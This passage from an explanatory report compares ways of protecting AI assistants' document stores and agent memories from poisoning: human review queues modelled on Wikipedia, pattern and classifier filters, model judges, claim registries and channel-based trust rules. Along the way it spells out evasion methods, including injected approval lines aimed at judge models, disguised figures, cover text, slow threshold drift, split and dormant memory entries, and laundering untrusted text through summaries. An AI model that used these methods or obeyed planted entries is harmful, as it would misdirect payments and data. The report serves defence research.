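The mean wait is about 54 times the median because a small share of edits wait for days or weeks. Among articles with an edit still pending, the oldest unreviewed edit had waited almost 13 days on average. That figure is so much higher because it excludes edits that were reviewed quickly. A company should therefore look at the slowest 5% and the oldest waiting item as well as the median.

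Published figures for delays can also be unreliable. In an undated bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public tracker for Wikipedia's software, someone quotes a median delay of about three and a half hours for Hungarian Wikipedia but says the data are "completely wrong" because the statistics had stopped updating properly.

Even where FlaggedRevs works, it often creates more work than volunteers can do. According to *Outreachy 31*, a 2025 project description on Wikimedia Phabricator, the software tends to generate "a huge backlog", which Finnish Wikipedia handles with a bot that approves some edits automatically. The Wikimedia Foundation stopped accepting new installations in April 2017, citing technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain the software.

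English Wikipedia has a separate queue in which newer editors submit whole draft articles for review. Samwalton9-WMF (2025), a Wikimedia Foundation employee, analysed its workload in *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process changed over time?* Monthly submissions in 2025 were about 23% higher than the earlier average, while the number of different drafts was only about 13% higher. The submission count includes resubmitted drafts, which reviewers have to read again each time.

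Resubmission would raise a company's workload in the same way. If a fifth of all reviews end with someone sending in a corrected version, each document needs an average of $1/(1-0.2) = 1.25$ reviews. The 2,000 documents a day then take 125 hours, and the company needs 21 reviewers.

English Wikipedia's volunteers sometimes clear the draft queue with a campaign called a backlog drive. One drive brought the queue below 500 drafts in early June 2025, but the queue soon began to grow again, as it had after earlier drives. A drive adds reviewing capacity for a few weeks but doesn't change how quickly drafts normally arrive.

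These campaigns also show that people tend to avoid long or complex drafts at other times. Reviewers normally accept about 16% of drafts, but they accepted about 31% during the November 2023 drive. Some reviewers explained that they are more willing to take on long or complex drafts during a drive, so good articles that have waited a long time get read. If a company's reviewers choose their own documents, they could similarly approve canteen menus in minutes and leave a complicated supplier contract for weeks.

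The figures are rough. Samwalton9-WMF counted standard phrases in edit summaries and asked colleagues to check the method, and the first official analysis of the same question was inconclusive. The figures also don't show that AI-written junk caused the increase, since reviewers accepted about the same share of drafts as before.

### What a company can't copy from Wikipedia

The German result is encouraging, but volunteers on German Wikipedia read only a minority of the changes, because trusted editors make most of the edits and skip the queue. The pool of reviewers is also unusually large. The June 2024 page lists 22,025 people with review rights, more than a company could realistically assign to a document queue.

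Wikipedia's reviewers also have an easier task. They look mainly for vandalism and obvious mistakes, often in a few changed words in an article whose earlier version they have already approved. If they miss a false date, any reader can look it up and correct it later. A company's reviewer may get a 40-page contract with no earlier version. If it contains a wrong bank account number for a supplier, the correct one is not public, and the few people who could recognise the mistake may never see the assistant's answer.

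Tran and colleagues' measure of quality doesn't capture this risk because it counts an edit as bad only if another editor undid it. A plausible falsehood that nobody noticed therefore counts as a good edit. The study shows that people can keep visible vandalism away from readers on a large scale, but it gives no evidence that they can keep forged notices out of a private store.

### Where people can review everything

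The table shows the staffing calculation for four kinds of store. All the volumes and times are assumptions. A real team would need about a fifth more people than calculated to keep its queue stable.

| Store | Items to review | Time for each | Review time | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small policy library | 10 changes a week | 20 minutes | 3.3 hours a week | Part of one job |
| Company-wide feed | 2,000 documents a day | 3 minutes | 100 hours a day | 17 |
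| Crawled corpus of one million pages | 10,000 changed pages a day | 3 minutes | 500 hours a day | 84 |
| Agent memory for 1,000 users | 20,000 notes a day | 30 seconds | 167 hours a day | 28 |

Full manual review is practical for the policy library. Even if the number of changes doubled and each one took an hour, the work would fill 20 hours a week. That would leave the reviewer time to phone a supplier or ask the finance director whether a draft is final. The main risk is that reviews stop when the only reviewer is away, so the library needs a deputy reviewer.

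Reviewing every document in the company-wide feed makes sense only if the documents are valuable enough to justify about 20 salaries. Most companies would do better to review every document in a narrow category. If 1% of the documents concern payments or contracts, 20 arrive each day, and one person can review them in five hours at 15 minutes each. The company then needs a reliable way to recognise those documents and some other check for the remaining 1,980.

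Manual review can't keep up with a crawled corpus. The first load would take 50,000 hours to review, and the 84 reviewers in the table would then handle only the pages that change. Machine-written collections grow even faster. Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles in October 2025 and now has more than 6 million by its own count. At three minutes each, the additional articles alone would take over 250,000 hours to review. People could still approve the much shorter list of sites that the crawler visits, but this would leave the individual pages unchecked.

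Having each user approve their own agent's notes reduces the work to ten minutes a day per user, assuming 20 notes at 30 seconds each. But users would probably start approving notes by habit, since each would face 100 requests in a working week, usually in the middle of another task. A company can more realistically have a person review only the notes that would be shared with other users or saved as reusable procedures, because mistakes in those affect the most people.

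## What does automated review catch, and what does it miss?

Automated review catches many texts that look like attacks, such as commands addressed to the model. It lets well-written false statements through unless it compares them with a source outside the text. A program can check the 2,000 documents a day that would occupy 17 reviewers, so most companies will want one. The checks it runs determine whether it stops the forged bank notice. The table lists the main types of check, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

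| Check | What it takes in | What it computes | What it can establish about the forged notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and secrets | The raw text and its metadata | Length, encoding, and matches with the form of a password or card number | The file is well formed and contains no password |
| Pattern rules | The text | Matches with a list of suspicious phrases | It contains none of those phrases |
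| Outlier detection | The text or its vector, and a sample of normal text | How far the text departs from the sample | It resembles other supplier notices |
| Trained classifier | The text | Its resemblance to attacks in the training data | It doesn't resemble those attacks |
| Language model as judge | The text, reviewing instructions, and sometimes the source or a summary of the store | A verdict based on general knowledge | It seems plausible |
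| Comparison with existing knowledge | The claims in the text and a trusted record | Agreement or conflict | Its account number differs from the one on file |

Only the comparison in the last row checks the account number itself. It takes little computation, but someone has to keep the trusted record up to date, and many documents have no such record.

### Format checks and pattern rules

Karunanidhi measured several of these checks on Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Aegis screens each new entry in up to four stages:

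1. Input validation limits the entry's length and the complexity of its metadata, and checks its encoding.
2. Secret detection looks for passwords, personal data, payment-card numbers and API keys, which are passwords that programs use.
3. Pattern rules look for phrases that override the model's instructions, give it a new role or tell it to send data elsewhere.
4. A language model classifies the entry. Aegis calls it only if the entry came through an untrusted or unknown channel, if other agents will be able to read it, or if the pattern rules found it suspicious but let it pass.

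Aegis flags an entry if any of its stages does. Karunanidhi compared it with other detectors on 263 direct injections, which are commands addressed to a model, and 250 indirect injections, which are commands hidden in material that an agent would get from a tool. Karunanidhi also tested the detectors on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences with words that often appear in attacks. The table shows the percentage of each set that each configuration flagged, for six of the ten configurations tested.

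| System | Direct injections | Indirect injections | Harmless text with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few simple patterns | 14.4 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Aegis, stages 1 to 3 | 14.4 | 62.0 | 1.5 |
| Aegis, all four stages, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 3.5 |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 41.4 | 66.0 | 42.8 |
| Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 classifier | 22.8 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 alone, as judge | 75.7 | 93.2 | 3.5 |

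The study's abstract reports the 83.2% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but the two figures come from different configurations. The four-stage pipeline flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences. The first three stages alone flagged 1.5%, but they caught only 62% of the indirect injections.

All 155 catches behind that 62% came from secret detection, because those attacks contained strings that looked like passwords or keys. The pattern rules for spotting injections caught no indirect injections, so an attacker who left out such strings would probably get past all three stages. On direct injections, the rules did no better than the few simple patterns in the first row.

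The first three stages are still worth running. They take tens of microseconds per entry, compared with about 200 milliseconds for the trained classifiers, and a company has its own reasons to keep passwords out of an assistant's memory. They also blocked little ordinary content. When Karunanidhi loaded 124,462 exchanges from ordinary chat histories, Aegis refused 109 as suspected password leaks. Those 109 were conversations about software settings, and none contained an answer the test needed.

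### Text that looks unusual

Outlier detection doesn't require a list of attacks. One version measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a text of $n$ word pieces $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

Text optimised by computer to attract a retriever often reads like gibberish and gets a high perplexity score. A forged letter in ordinary business English scores low, while a genuine note full of server names and settings may score high.

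In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 1,227 attacks against agents' memories. Without any defence, the agents gave the attacker's answer 62.6% of the time. With the filter, they still did so 58.6% of the time, and their accuracy on tasks with no attack fell from 94.4% to 61.3%. The filter had mostly thrown away useful memories. With a modified version that also measured how far an entry departed from existing memories, attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time and accuracy was 93.2%.

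Another version of outlier detection flags a submission if its vector lies far from those of similar documents. This fails when the attacker changes only a number. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) made 174 changes to the figures in 12 passages written in the style of US government guidance, and measured how far each passage's vector moved. Raising a tax deduction from \$22,500 to \$72,500 left the old and new vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With one encoder, changes of more than 100% moved the vector no further on average than changes of less than 1%. A filter that flagged any drop in similarity of 0.05 or more would have caught none of the 174 changes with either of the two encoders tested.

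Patil explains this with a bound. Many encoders produce a vector for each of the $n$ word pieces in a passage and then average them. If an edit changes $t$ of those pieces, and no piece's vector moves by more than $B$, the average moves by at most

$$\frac{t}{n}\,B.$$

The size of the number doesn't appear in the formula, and in a long passage $t/n$ is tiny. Patil presents the bound as a theorem, but the proof assumes that the vectors of the unedited words stay the same. In modern encoders, each word's vector depends on the words around it, so an edit shifts them all a little. The bound is therefore better as an intuition than as a proof. The measurements don't depend on it, and they are a bad sign for any filter that looks for odd vectors. A forged notice that copies a genuine one and changes the account number would have almost the same vector as a document already in the store, so the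 filter might rate it as more normal than the day's genuine submissions.

### Detectors that learn one kind of attack

Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless text. The classifier then scores new text by which group it resembles, but the resemblance may be superficial. The DeBERTa classifier in Karunanidhi's test flagged 42.8% of harmless sentences with trigger words but only about 4% of ordinary text, which suggests that it had partly learned the vocabulary of attacks. Such a filter would keep much of what staff wrote about security out of an assistant's memory.

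A classifier can also do very well on the attack its developers had in mind and fail on a close relative. Xu and colleagues built a detector for planted passages that repeat a target question and add assertive filler. It splits a passage in half and measures how similar the halves are, since repetition makes them alike. It adds a measure of how far the passage lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the store, and refuses the passage if the total exceeds a threshold. The team chose the threshold on one set of texts and then tested it once on 512 new ones:

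| Test texts | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of the kind the detector was built for | 128 | 125 (98%) |
| Attacks that end in natural-sounding cover text | 64 | 4 (6%) |
| Clean posts | 320 | 65 (20%) |

The cover text probably works by making the two halves of the passage less alike. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could find this trick in minutes. The detector refused a larger share of clean posts than of disguised attacks, so against those attacks it did worse than refusing posts at random.

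Overall, the detector caught 129 of 192 attacks, or 67%. It would have caught 52% if Xu and colleagues had tested equal numbers of each kind of attack. Because the rate depends on the mix of attacks, a company given a single detection rate by a vendor should ask which attacks it covers, and whether the developers had seen those attacks when they set the threshold.

### A model that reads the submission

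A language model can judge text that no list or training set covered. Used alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more injections in Karunanidhi's test than the full Aegis pipeline that used the same model, and had the same false alarm rate on NotInject. Aegis flags anything that any stage flags, so its model stage must have missed attacks that the model caught on its own. The difference may come from the wording of the instructions, the conditions for calling the model, or the confidence required to flag text.

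A judge's assessment depends on the information the company gives it. In MemPoison, the judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It received the proposed memory, a label for its source and a shortened summary of the agent's existing memories, then returned a risk score. It had no access to the questions users would later ask. A judge given only the text of the forged notice would have even less information. It could correctly report that suppliers sometimes change banks and that the letter looks normal.

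An attacker can also use the submission to manipulate the model that reviews it. The software sends the model its reviewing instructions and the submission as one sequence of text. Marks around the submission can show where it begins and ends, but the model may still follow an instruction inside them. For example, a forger could add a line saying that the compliance team has already checked the notice and that reviewers should approve it.

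The forger can also influence a model without giving it orders. Patil notes that a passage could describe a false tax figure as the result of the 2026 adjustment, which gives a model a reason to accept the conflict with older documents. Patil didn't test this, but the general problem occurred in RAGForensics, Zhang and colleagues' tracing tool, when instructions in planted passages misled its judging model.

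A company can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools and accepting only a verdict in a fixed format. The worst a misled judge can then do is return the wrong verdict. It also helps if the judge can add a refusal but can't cancel one, as in Aegis, where a favorable verdict from the model doesn't remove a flag raised by the rules.

### Why 360 false statements passed

Karunanidhi also ran the Aegis screening on the plain false chat entries, such as the one about 15 Spotify playlists. A model had written three such entries for each of 120 questions, reusing words from the question. All 360 arrived through an untrusted channel, which is enough to trigger the model stage under Aegis's rules.

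Aegis refused none of the planted entries. One came first in the search results for every question, and planted entries filled 20% of the 15 places, or three places, so the system must have retrieved all three false entries for practically every question. This helps explain how entries that made up only 1.2% of the store could cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300.

The three entries for each question are nearly identical, so it is safer to count 120 independent trials than 360. With no catches in 120 trials, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, which would hardly change the conclusion.

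Karunanidhi argues that a better detector of the same kind wouldn't help, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information from outside the text. The forged notice that copies a genuine one and changes only the digits supports this argument. A program that reads only the notice has no more information than a human reader, so it can reject half of such forgeries only by also rejecting half of the genuine notices.

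The argument is weaker for well-known facts. A model judge would probably flag a passage about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI, because its training data included information about Apple. That knowledge comes from outside the passage, so Karunanidhi's principle still holds, but a program that receives only the text can catch some falsehoods. Because the training data ends at a certain date, the same judge might also reject a true report that Apple had since appointed a new chief executive.

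Attackers also have habits that a program can look for. Karunanidhi's false entries came in groups of three, with each group repeating one claim in slightly different words. A program that compared new entries with one another could detect this repetition, just as Xu and colleagues' detector detected repetition within a passage. But it would only be detecting the attacker's method, so it would miss a single false entry that had no reworded copies.

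The right answers were already in the store. One user had mentioned having 20 Spotify playlists in an earlier conversation, but Aegis's screening didn't check that conversation when a new entry gave the number as 15. The result of 0 out of 360 therefore shows the limit of reading each entry by itself. It doesn't rule out automated checks that compare an entry with other records, though a mismatch wouldn't prove the new entry false, since the user may have deleted five playlists.

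Karunanidhi's company builds the system. The zero result is still credible, because a developer has little reason to invent a complete failure of their own product. The comparison with rival detectors deserves more caution, although Karunanidhi did publish the rows in which a handful of simple patterns matched part of Aegis and a model working alone beat the whole pipeline. Karunanidhi also planned a test with an attacker who adapts to the screening but didn't finish it in time.

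### Checking a number against other sources

RAGShield, the system described in Patil's paper, compares the figures themselves. It turns each figure in a document into a four-part claim. For example, "The standard deduction for single filers is \$15,500" becomes a subject (standard deduction), a qualifier (single filer), a value (15,500) and a unit (US dollars). It recognises subjects with 120 hand-written patterns. When a sentence doesn't name its subject, as in many tax worksheets, it takes one from a nearby sentence.

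It then looks the claim up in a registry, a database of the values that other passages give for the same thing. The share of other sources that agree is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{other sources with the same value}}{\text{all other sources for that claim}}.$$

If three other sources give the deduction as \$15,000, then $\kappa = 0/3 = 0$ and the program marks the new claim as suspicious. If $\kappa$ is above 0.8 and there are at least two other sources, it marks the claim as verified. In between, it marks the claim as disputed. The program also checks claims against a calendar. The IRS, the US tax agency, announces new amounts in October or November, so a new amount in May is suspicious whatever the document looks like. Patil designed the system to work even against an insider with a valid signing key. The system adds about 7 milliseconds per document.

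For the main test, Patil took 2,742 passages from five IRS publications and found 86 claims that appeared in at least two passages. Patil then created 430 attacks by altering each claim in five ways, such as adding \$1, adding \$1,000, or imitating last year's amount. RAGShield flagged all 430, while a filter that used only vectors missed 82% of them.

The test's design almost guaranteed the perfect score. Every altered figure had a correct copy elsewhere in the registry, so a program that compares numbers exactly could fail only by misreading one. Of the registry's 199 different claims, 113 had no second passage to confirm them, and the test left those out. The "other sources" were often just other pages from the same agency.

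The false-alarm test has the opposite weakness, because Patil ran RAGShield on 100 general passages that contained no government figures. It had nothing to compare and raised no alarms, so how often it would flag a correct figure remains unknown. When the IRS raises a deduction, every older passage disagrees with the new one and $\kappa$ is 0, as in an attack. The calendar is meant to handle this, but Patil tested it on only eight cases.

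Patil also tried seven ways of disguising a false figure, in 139 tests:

| Disguise | Tests | Escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike digits | 24 | 0 |
| A relative claim ("increased by") | 24 | 0 |
| A claim split across sentences | 24 | 0 |
| A correction in a footnote | 24 | 0 |
| A number in words | 3 | 3 |
| A percentage of last year's amount ("103.3%") | 16 | 16 |
| An abbreviation ("\$15.5K") | 24 | 24 |

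In all 43 escapes, the program failed to find the false figure in the text. Patil argues that the wording that caused this also makes the assistant less likely to repeat the figure. That may be true of the percentage, which requires a calculation, but a current model should have no trouble with "\$15.5K". Patil's only test of full answers used TinyLlama, a very small model, on eight questions.

The obvious fix, which Patil suggests, is to have a language model extract the claims. This would probably catch all three disguises, but it would also reintroduce a model that the attacker can influence. Still, a model that only copies out a number gives the attacker less opportunity to manipulate the result than one that decides whether a notice is genuine.

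Detection also depends on how accurate the registry is. In a smaller test with three sources for each claim, RAGShield detected 83% of false figures when all three sources were correct and 46% when all three were poisoned. When most sources are false, the program can flag the correct figure.

This method suits bank details well because a company already has a register of its suppliers' accounts. Any notice with a different number, forged or genuine, would produce a conflict. The program couldn't determine whether the notice was forged, but the accountant would know which of the day's notices needed a phone call. The method would be much less useful against a false sentence about which manager may approve a refund, since few companies keep a table of such facts and the program has no patterns for them.

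### Refusing whatever contradicts memory

An agent's notes can rarely be checked against an official register, so some defences compare each new entry with what the agent already remembers. MemPoison compares this approach with several others. Gao and colleagues ran their 1,227 attacks on ten language models with three memory designs. Some attacks use a single harmful entry, some split a falsehood across several harmless-looking entries, and some plant an entry that has no effect until a particular task comes up. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced the attacker's answer, averaged over the models.

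| Defence | All attacks | Single entry | Divided | Dormant | Accuracy with no attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 94.4 |
| Novelty filter | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 | 94.0 |
| PromptGuard, a trained classifier | 27.7 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 | 93.3 |
| Consistency check | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 93.7 |
| Language model as judge | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 93.8 |
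| Consistency, novelty and ranking by source | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 93.8 |

The consistency check is the best single defence against a lone harmful entry. It compares a new entry with each trusted memory and computes a risk,

$$r = \min(1,\; 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u),$$

where $a$ is the overlap in wording, $s$ shows whether a detail such as a web or email address has changed, and $u$ shows whether the entry uses words like "update" or "replace". It refuses the entry if $r$ exceeds 0.58 for any trusted memory.

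Suppose a supplier really has changed banks, and the program treats an account number like an address. The number differs, so $s = 1$, and the supplier has written to ask the company to update its records, so $u = 1$. Those two terms give 0.55. A 7% overlap in wording then pushes the risk over the limit, and any letter about the supplier's account will share that much with the existing record. The check would refuse nearly every honest change of bank details along with the forged ones.

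The table's last column doesn't show this problem. Gao and colleagues loaded the agents' original memories without applying the consistency check or the novelty filter, and those memories were enough to complete the tasks, so an agent that rejected every later update would still have scored well.

A low attack success rate can hide a loss of accuracy, as a control experiment by Gao and colleagues shows. They removed a necessary fact from an agent's original memory, supplied it later as a legitimate update, and asked a question that depended on it. With a "defence" that rejects every new entry, attacks succeeded only 3.7% of the time, lower than any overall result in the table, but the agent answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly. Gao and colleagues give no matching accuracy for the consistency check, so its effect on correct answers is unknown. Nothing the attacker wrote could enter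 memory in the control, so the 3.7% presumably reflects guesses and scoring errors. The consistency check's 4.8% against single entries therefore looks close to the lowest score possible.

For defences with an adjustable threshold, the team also aimed to keep 85% of clean memories, accepting a loss of about 15%. But the benchmark probably makes these defences look weaker against crude attacks than they are, because human reviewers threw out 1,007 of the 2,575 candidate cases, and many of those were single-entry attacks that were too easy to spot.

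### Harm that no single entry contains

Attacks divided across several entries are harder to stop because each entry may be harmless by itself. An attacker could tell an assistant on Monday that a supplier has two bank accounts, on Wednesday that the supplier prefers the newer one, and on Friday the newer account's number. None of these entries contradicts the record of the old account. The assistant will direct a payment to the attacker only if it later retrieves them together. In MemPoison, when agents retrieved all the pieces of a divided attack, the pieces pushed the answer towards the one the attacker wanted in 83.6% of cases.

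A dormant entry may look like an ordinary work instruction. One of Gao and colleagues' examples tells the agent to send a blind copy of each month-end report to an outside address. Many companies do send reports to outside auditors, so a write-time check has to determine whether the address is legitimate before there is a report to send. Even with write-time defences on, 47% of the dormant attacks got into memory, came up in a later search and influenced the answer. The model judge did better on these attacks than the consistency check, probably because a new rule about copying reports doesn't contradict anything already in memory but may still look suspicious.

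Slow change can defeat a comparison too. Suppose a company's hotel limit is \$200 a night, and a program flags any new limit that differs from the last accepted one by more than 5%. An attacker who raises the limit by 4% a month never triggers it. After two years the limit is

$$200 \times 1.04^{24} \approx \$513.$$

A Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences also found that checks looking at one step at a time missed slow drift. Patil lists gradual changes over several update cycles as a problem for future work.

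In the hotel example, if the program compared each new limit with the last one the finance director signed, it would raise an alarm in the second month. The company would have to store the signed limit where the assistant's ordinary updates can't overwrite it.

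## What do trusted-source rules add, and how do they fail?

A trusted-source rule admits or favours a document because of where it came from, whatever it says. Applying the rule takes almost no work, so a company can use it on every document, and it keeps out documents from most strangers. It fails when a trusted person is dishonest or hacked, or when untrusted text is mistakenly labelled as trusted on its way into memory. It can also keep out a correct answer that comes from a source the company doesn't trust.

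### Four rules and what each one proves

| Rule | What the software does | What a pass proves | How the forged bank notice could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Admits anything from a listed site, folder or account | The notice came by that route | The forger gets into the supplier's account |
| Signature check | Admits a document if its signature matches a known key | Someone with the key signed exactly this text | The forger steals the key, or a key holder is the forger |
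| Reputation score | Admits a document if its source scores above a threshold | The source has a good record or good credentials | The forger uses a source with a good record |
| Trust label in ranking | Keeps every item but ranks those from trusted channels higher | The item arrived through that channel | The notice matches the question so closely that it ranks high anyway |

All four rules give evidence of a document's origin, and a signature also shows its integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the text since it was signed. None of them shows that the account number is right. An honest clerk at the supplier can mistype a digit, sign the notice and upload it through the correct portal. The manifest in He's building-regulations study combined an allowlist with an integrity check, but it couldn't have caught an error in an approved file either.

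Product descriptions can make integrity checks sound more protective than they are. Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*, the package page for the system that Karunanidhi tested, advertises a signature on every stored memory. The software computes a code from the text and a secret key, so it can detect later changes made by anyone without the key. But the false entry about 15 Spotify playlists would presumably have received a valid code when it arrived, and the code would then have protected the false number from tampering.

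### Approving sources instead of documents

Suppose the 2,000 documents a day that need a team of 17 come from 60 sources. If one person spends a day a year examining each source, the work takes 60 days a year, even if every source doubles its output.

Trusted-source rules save work because each approval covers many more documents. Over 250 working days, the average source sends about 8,300 documents, and the person who approved it may have read ten of them. Instead of asking whether each notice is genuine, the company has to ask who can log in to the supplier's portal, who holds the signing keys, who checks a page before it goes live, and how soon anyone would report a break-in. A site with excellent passwords may still let a trainee change the payment page without anyone else checking it.

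Reputation scores also need upkeep. A new source has no record, so the software must either trust it too early or ignore it for a while. An insider with years of accurate documents can use that record to get one forgery accepted. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of defences that act when a user asks a question, tested a system that updated its record of each source from its own decisions. The system eventually demoted every honest source. This can happen because a wrong rejection lowers a source's score, which makes the next wrong rejection more likely.

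The design in that study therefore sends each contradiction between sources to a person to settle, rather than updating trust automatically, and recalculates the trust scores if that decision is later reversed. This makes the scores more reliable but brings back some of the human work they were supposed to save.

### A reputation gate against noise

The best results for a source-based gate come from Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*. Their gate gives each incoming fact $K$ a score,

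$$S(K) = w_1 s_{\text{rep}} + w_2 s_{\text{nov}} + w_3 s_{\text{src}}.$$

$s_{\text{rep}}$ is the source's reputation, $s_{\text{nov}}$ is novelty, and $s_{\text{src}}$ is the source's reliability, judged from metadata such as peer review. Novelty is 1 minus the fact's highest similarity to anything already in the store. The $w$'s are weights, and reputation gets most of the weight. Facts whose score reaches a threshold enter the searchable store. The rest go to an archive, from which the company can restore them.

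For their hardest test, Zahn and Chana invented 100 figures for how strongly certain drugs bind to certain proteins. A hash function generated the numbers, so no language model could have learned them in training. The team then added false facts by mixing up the drugs and proteins. They ran similar tests with facts from Wikipedia and recent research papers. They also compared the gate with a filter in which a model scores each retrieved passage before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with eight false facts for every true one.

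| Facts | No gate | Filter at question time | Gate at write time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 72.6 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| Recent research papers | 45.2 | 83.2 | 93.6 |
| Invented drug data | 32.0 | 80.2 | 96.6 |

Without a gate, the model did worst on the invented data, where it could not draw on its training. The filter at question time can choose only among the passages the search returns, and false passages may already have displaced the true one. The filter also needed nine model calls for each question, compared with one for the gate.

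These tests measured resistance to noise, because none of the false facts was made to look reputable. In the synthetic tests, true facts came from sources with good metadata and false ones from sources with bad metadata, so the metadata given to the gate came close to labeling each fact true or false. In one of these tests, the source label alone gave 100% accuracy, compared with 58% for novelty alone.

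Zahn and Chana tried to answer this objection by removing the source label from the Wikipedia test, which lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 96.4%. But the gate still had its other source signal, the reputation score, so the test doesn't show how the gate would perform if an attacker had a good reputation.

A further experiment comes closer to answering that question. The team put false facts in some verified sources but left those sources' good reputations intact. Accuracy was 98% with no such errors, 78% when 5% of the verified sources were wrong, and 30% when 30% were wrong. The test had only ten subjects in each of five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so it is uncertain exactly how fast accuracy falls. The errors were also random, whereas an attacker would put the false fact where it did the most damage.

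The gate has also barely been tested for false refusals. It admitted all 73 true facts in the main Wikipedia test, but these had good metadata. It might have sent a correct report from an unknown source to the archive. The novelty score could also cause false refusals, because a genuine change of bank details closely resembles the record it replaces and so scores low.

### An insider with a valid key

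Patil gives a short proof that a gate which checks only signatures is useless against an insider who can sign. The insider takes a genuine document, changes one number and signs the new version with a valid key. The gate verifies the signature, which is valid, and admits the document. If $A$ is this insider, then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A, \text{signature-only gate}) = \mathrm{ASR}(A, \text{no gate}),$$

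where ASR is the attack success rate.

The result follows almost directly from the definition of a signature, but companies can easily forget it when a system reports that a document is "verified". It also applies to an outsider who has stolen a key. Patil cites the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers inserted malicious code into updates that the company then signed and sent to its customers.

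The proof does not rule out signatures as a defence against people who cannot sign. If 5% of forgeries come from people who can sign, a gate that refuses unsigned documents stops the other 95%. A company can also limit the damage from a stolen key by restricting what each key may sign, so that the canteen manager's key works for menus but not for bank details.

The remaining cases require a check of the content itself. In the design by Xu and colleagues, an item must pass both a source check and a content check. Their experiments measured detection only by the content check. They used the source checks to confirm that the software passed results along correctly, so the experiments don't estimate how many attacks a source check would stop.

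### How untrusted text gains a trusted label

An outsider without a key may still get a trusted label, because an agent rewrites much of what it reads. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes three ways to do it:

- The agent summarises an untrusted page, and the software stores the summary as the agent's own note.
- A trusted tool repeats untrusted text. If the assistant sends the forged notice to the company's translation tool, the translation may carry the tool's label.
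- The attacker plants several copies of a claim, and a rule that counts agreement treats them as confirmation.

Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can use any of these to raise an item's authority. Let $D(x)$ be the authority that the defence gives to item $x$, and let $\tau$ be a sequence of such changes. The defence is malleable if, for some item,

$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x).$$

Summarising a harmful document can get it past a defence that reads the text, because the summary can make the text look harmless. It can also get the document past a defence that tracks which item came from which, if the summary breaks that record.

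Louck's alternative, TMA-NM, ties authority to the channel and never to the wording. It works in three steps:

1. When an item arrives, a monitor outside the model records its channel. Items from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the agent's own notes can only inform, and outside text can do neither until something else confirms it.
2. Anything made from untrusted text stays untrusted, including a summary or the output of a trusted tool that received the text as input.
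3. When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as a payment, the monitor checks whether the account number came from an untrusted item. If so, it allows the payment only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the number, or if the user approves that exact payment.

TMA-NM doesn't keep the forged notice out of memory. It keeps the agent from paying the forger because of it.

Louck tested this design and four alternatives on eight language models, using planted memories meant to trigger actions such as payments and data transfers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Every defence allowed all the legitimate actions that trusted sources had confirmed.

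| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 |
| Following the derivation record | 0 | 47 |
| Tracking data within one session, assuming memory is clean | 84 | 68 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

The derivation defence imitates MemLineage. This version accepted items whose records were inconclusive. Louck also tried refusing such items. That stopped attacks through summaries, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still worked, and the defence blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

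Louck built the versions of the rival defences used in the comparison, so it is less reliable than an independent one. The zeros for TMA-NM are also less surprising than they look, because the rule that decides whether the agent may act is the same as the definition of security in the proof. The tests therefore mostly confirm that the software applies the rule. They also show that the rule takes 1.3 microseconds per decision, compared with about two seconds for a model acting as judge.

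Tying trust to the channel a text arrives through also defeats text that merely claims authority. He found that the building-regulations assistant repeated made-up amendment notices in every case tested. One of Louck's attackers added phrases such as "[Bank-confirmed]" to the planted text, and the text got past a model judge in some runs. TMA-NM ignores such phrases because they arrive through the same untrusted channel as the rest of the text.

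OpenClaw already uses a simpler version of this idea. According to its documentation, once a tool returns material from the network, the software marks everything the assistant writes for the rest of that turn as untrusted for memory. This will mark some harmless notes too. The documentation warns that a tool with the necessary access can still write files directly, and it doesn't claim the system is immune to poisoning.

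### What the proof assumes

Louck's proof assumes that labels are correct when an item arrives, and that the attacker can't forge a channel, break the cryptography or control how the user gives approval. These are strong assumptions. For example, a monitor that counted the marketing prompts Microsoft found as the user's own words would give them the highest authority. To label them correctly, the monitor would have to distinguish text the user typed from text a link filled in.

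The confirming sources must also be independent. Louck requires them to have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data, and tested what happens when an attacker controls some of them. Compromising one source was not enough to authorise a payment, but compromising two independent sources was enough in 67% of runs. If the two shared an administrator or supplier, a monitor that accounted for this counted them as one and blocked the attack, but a monitor that only counted sources failed in 67% of runs.

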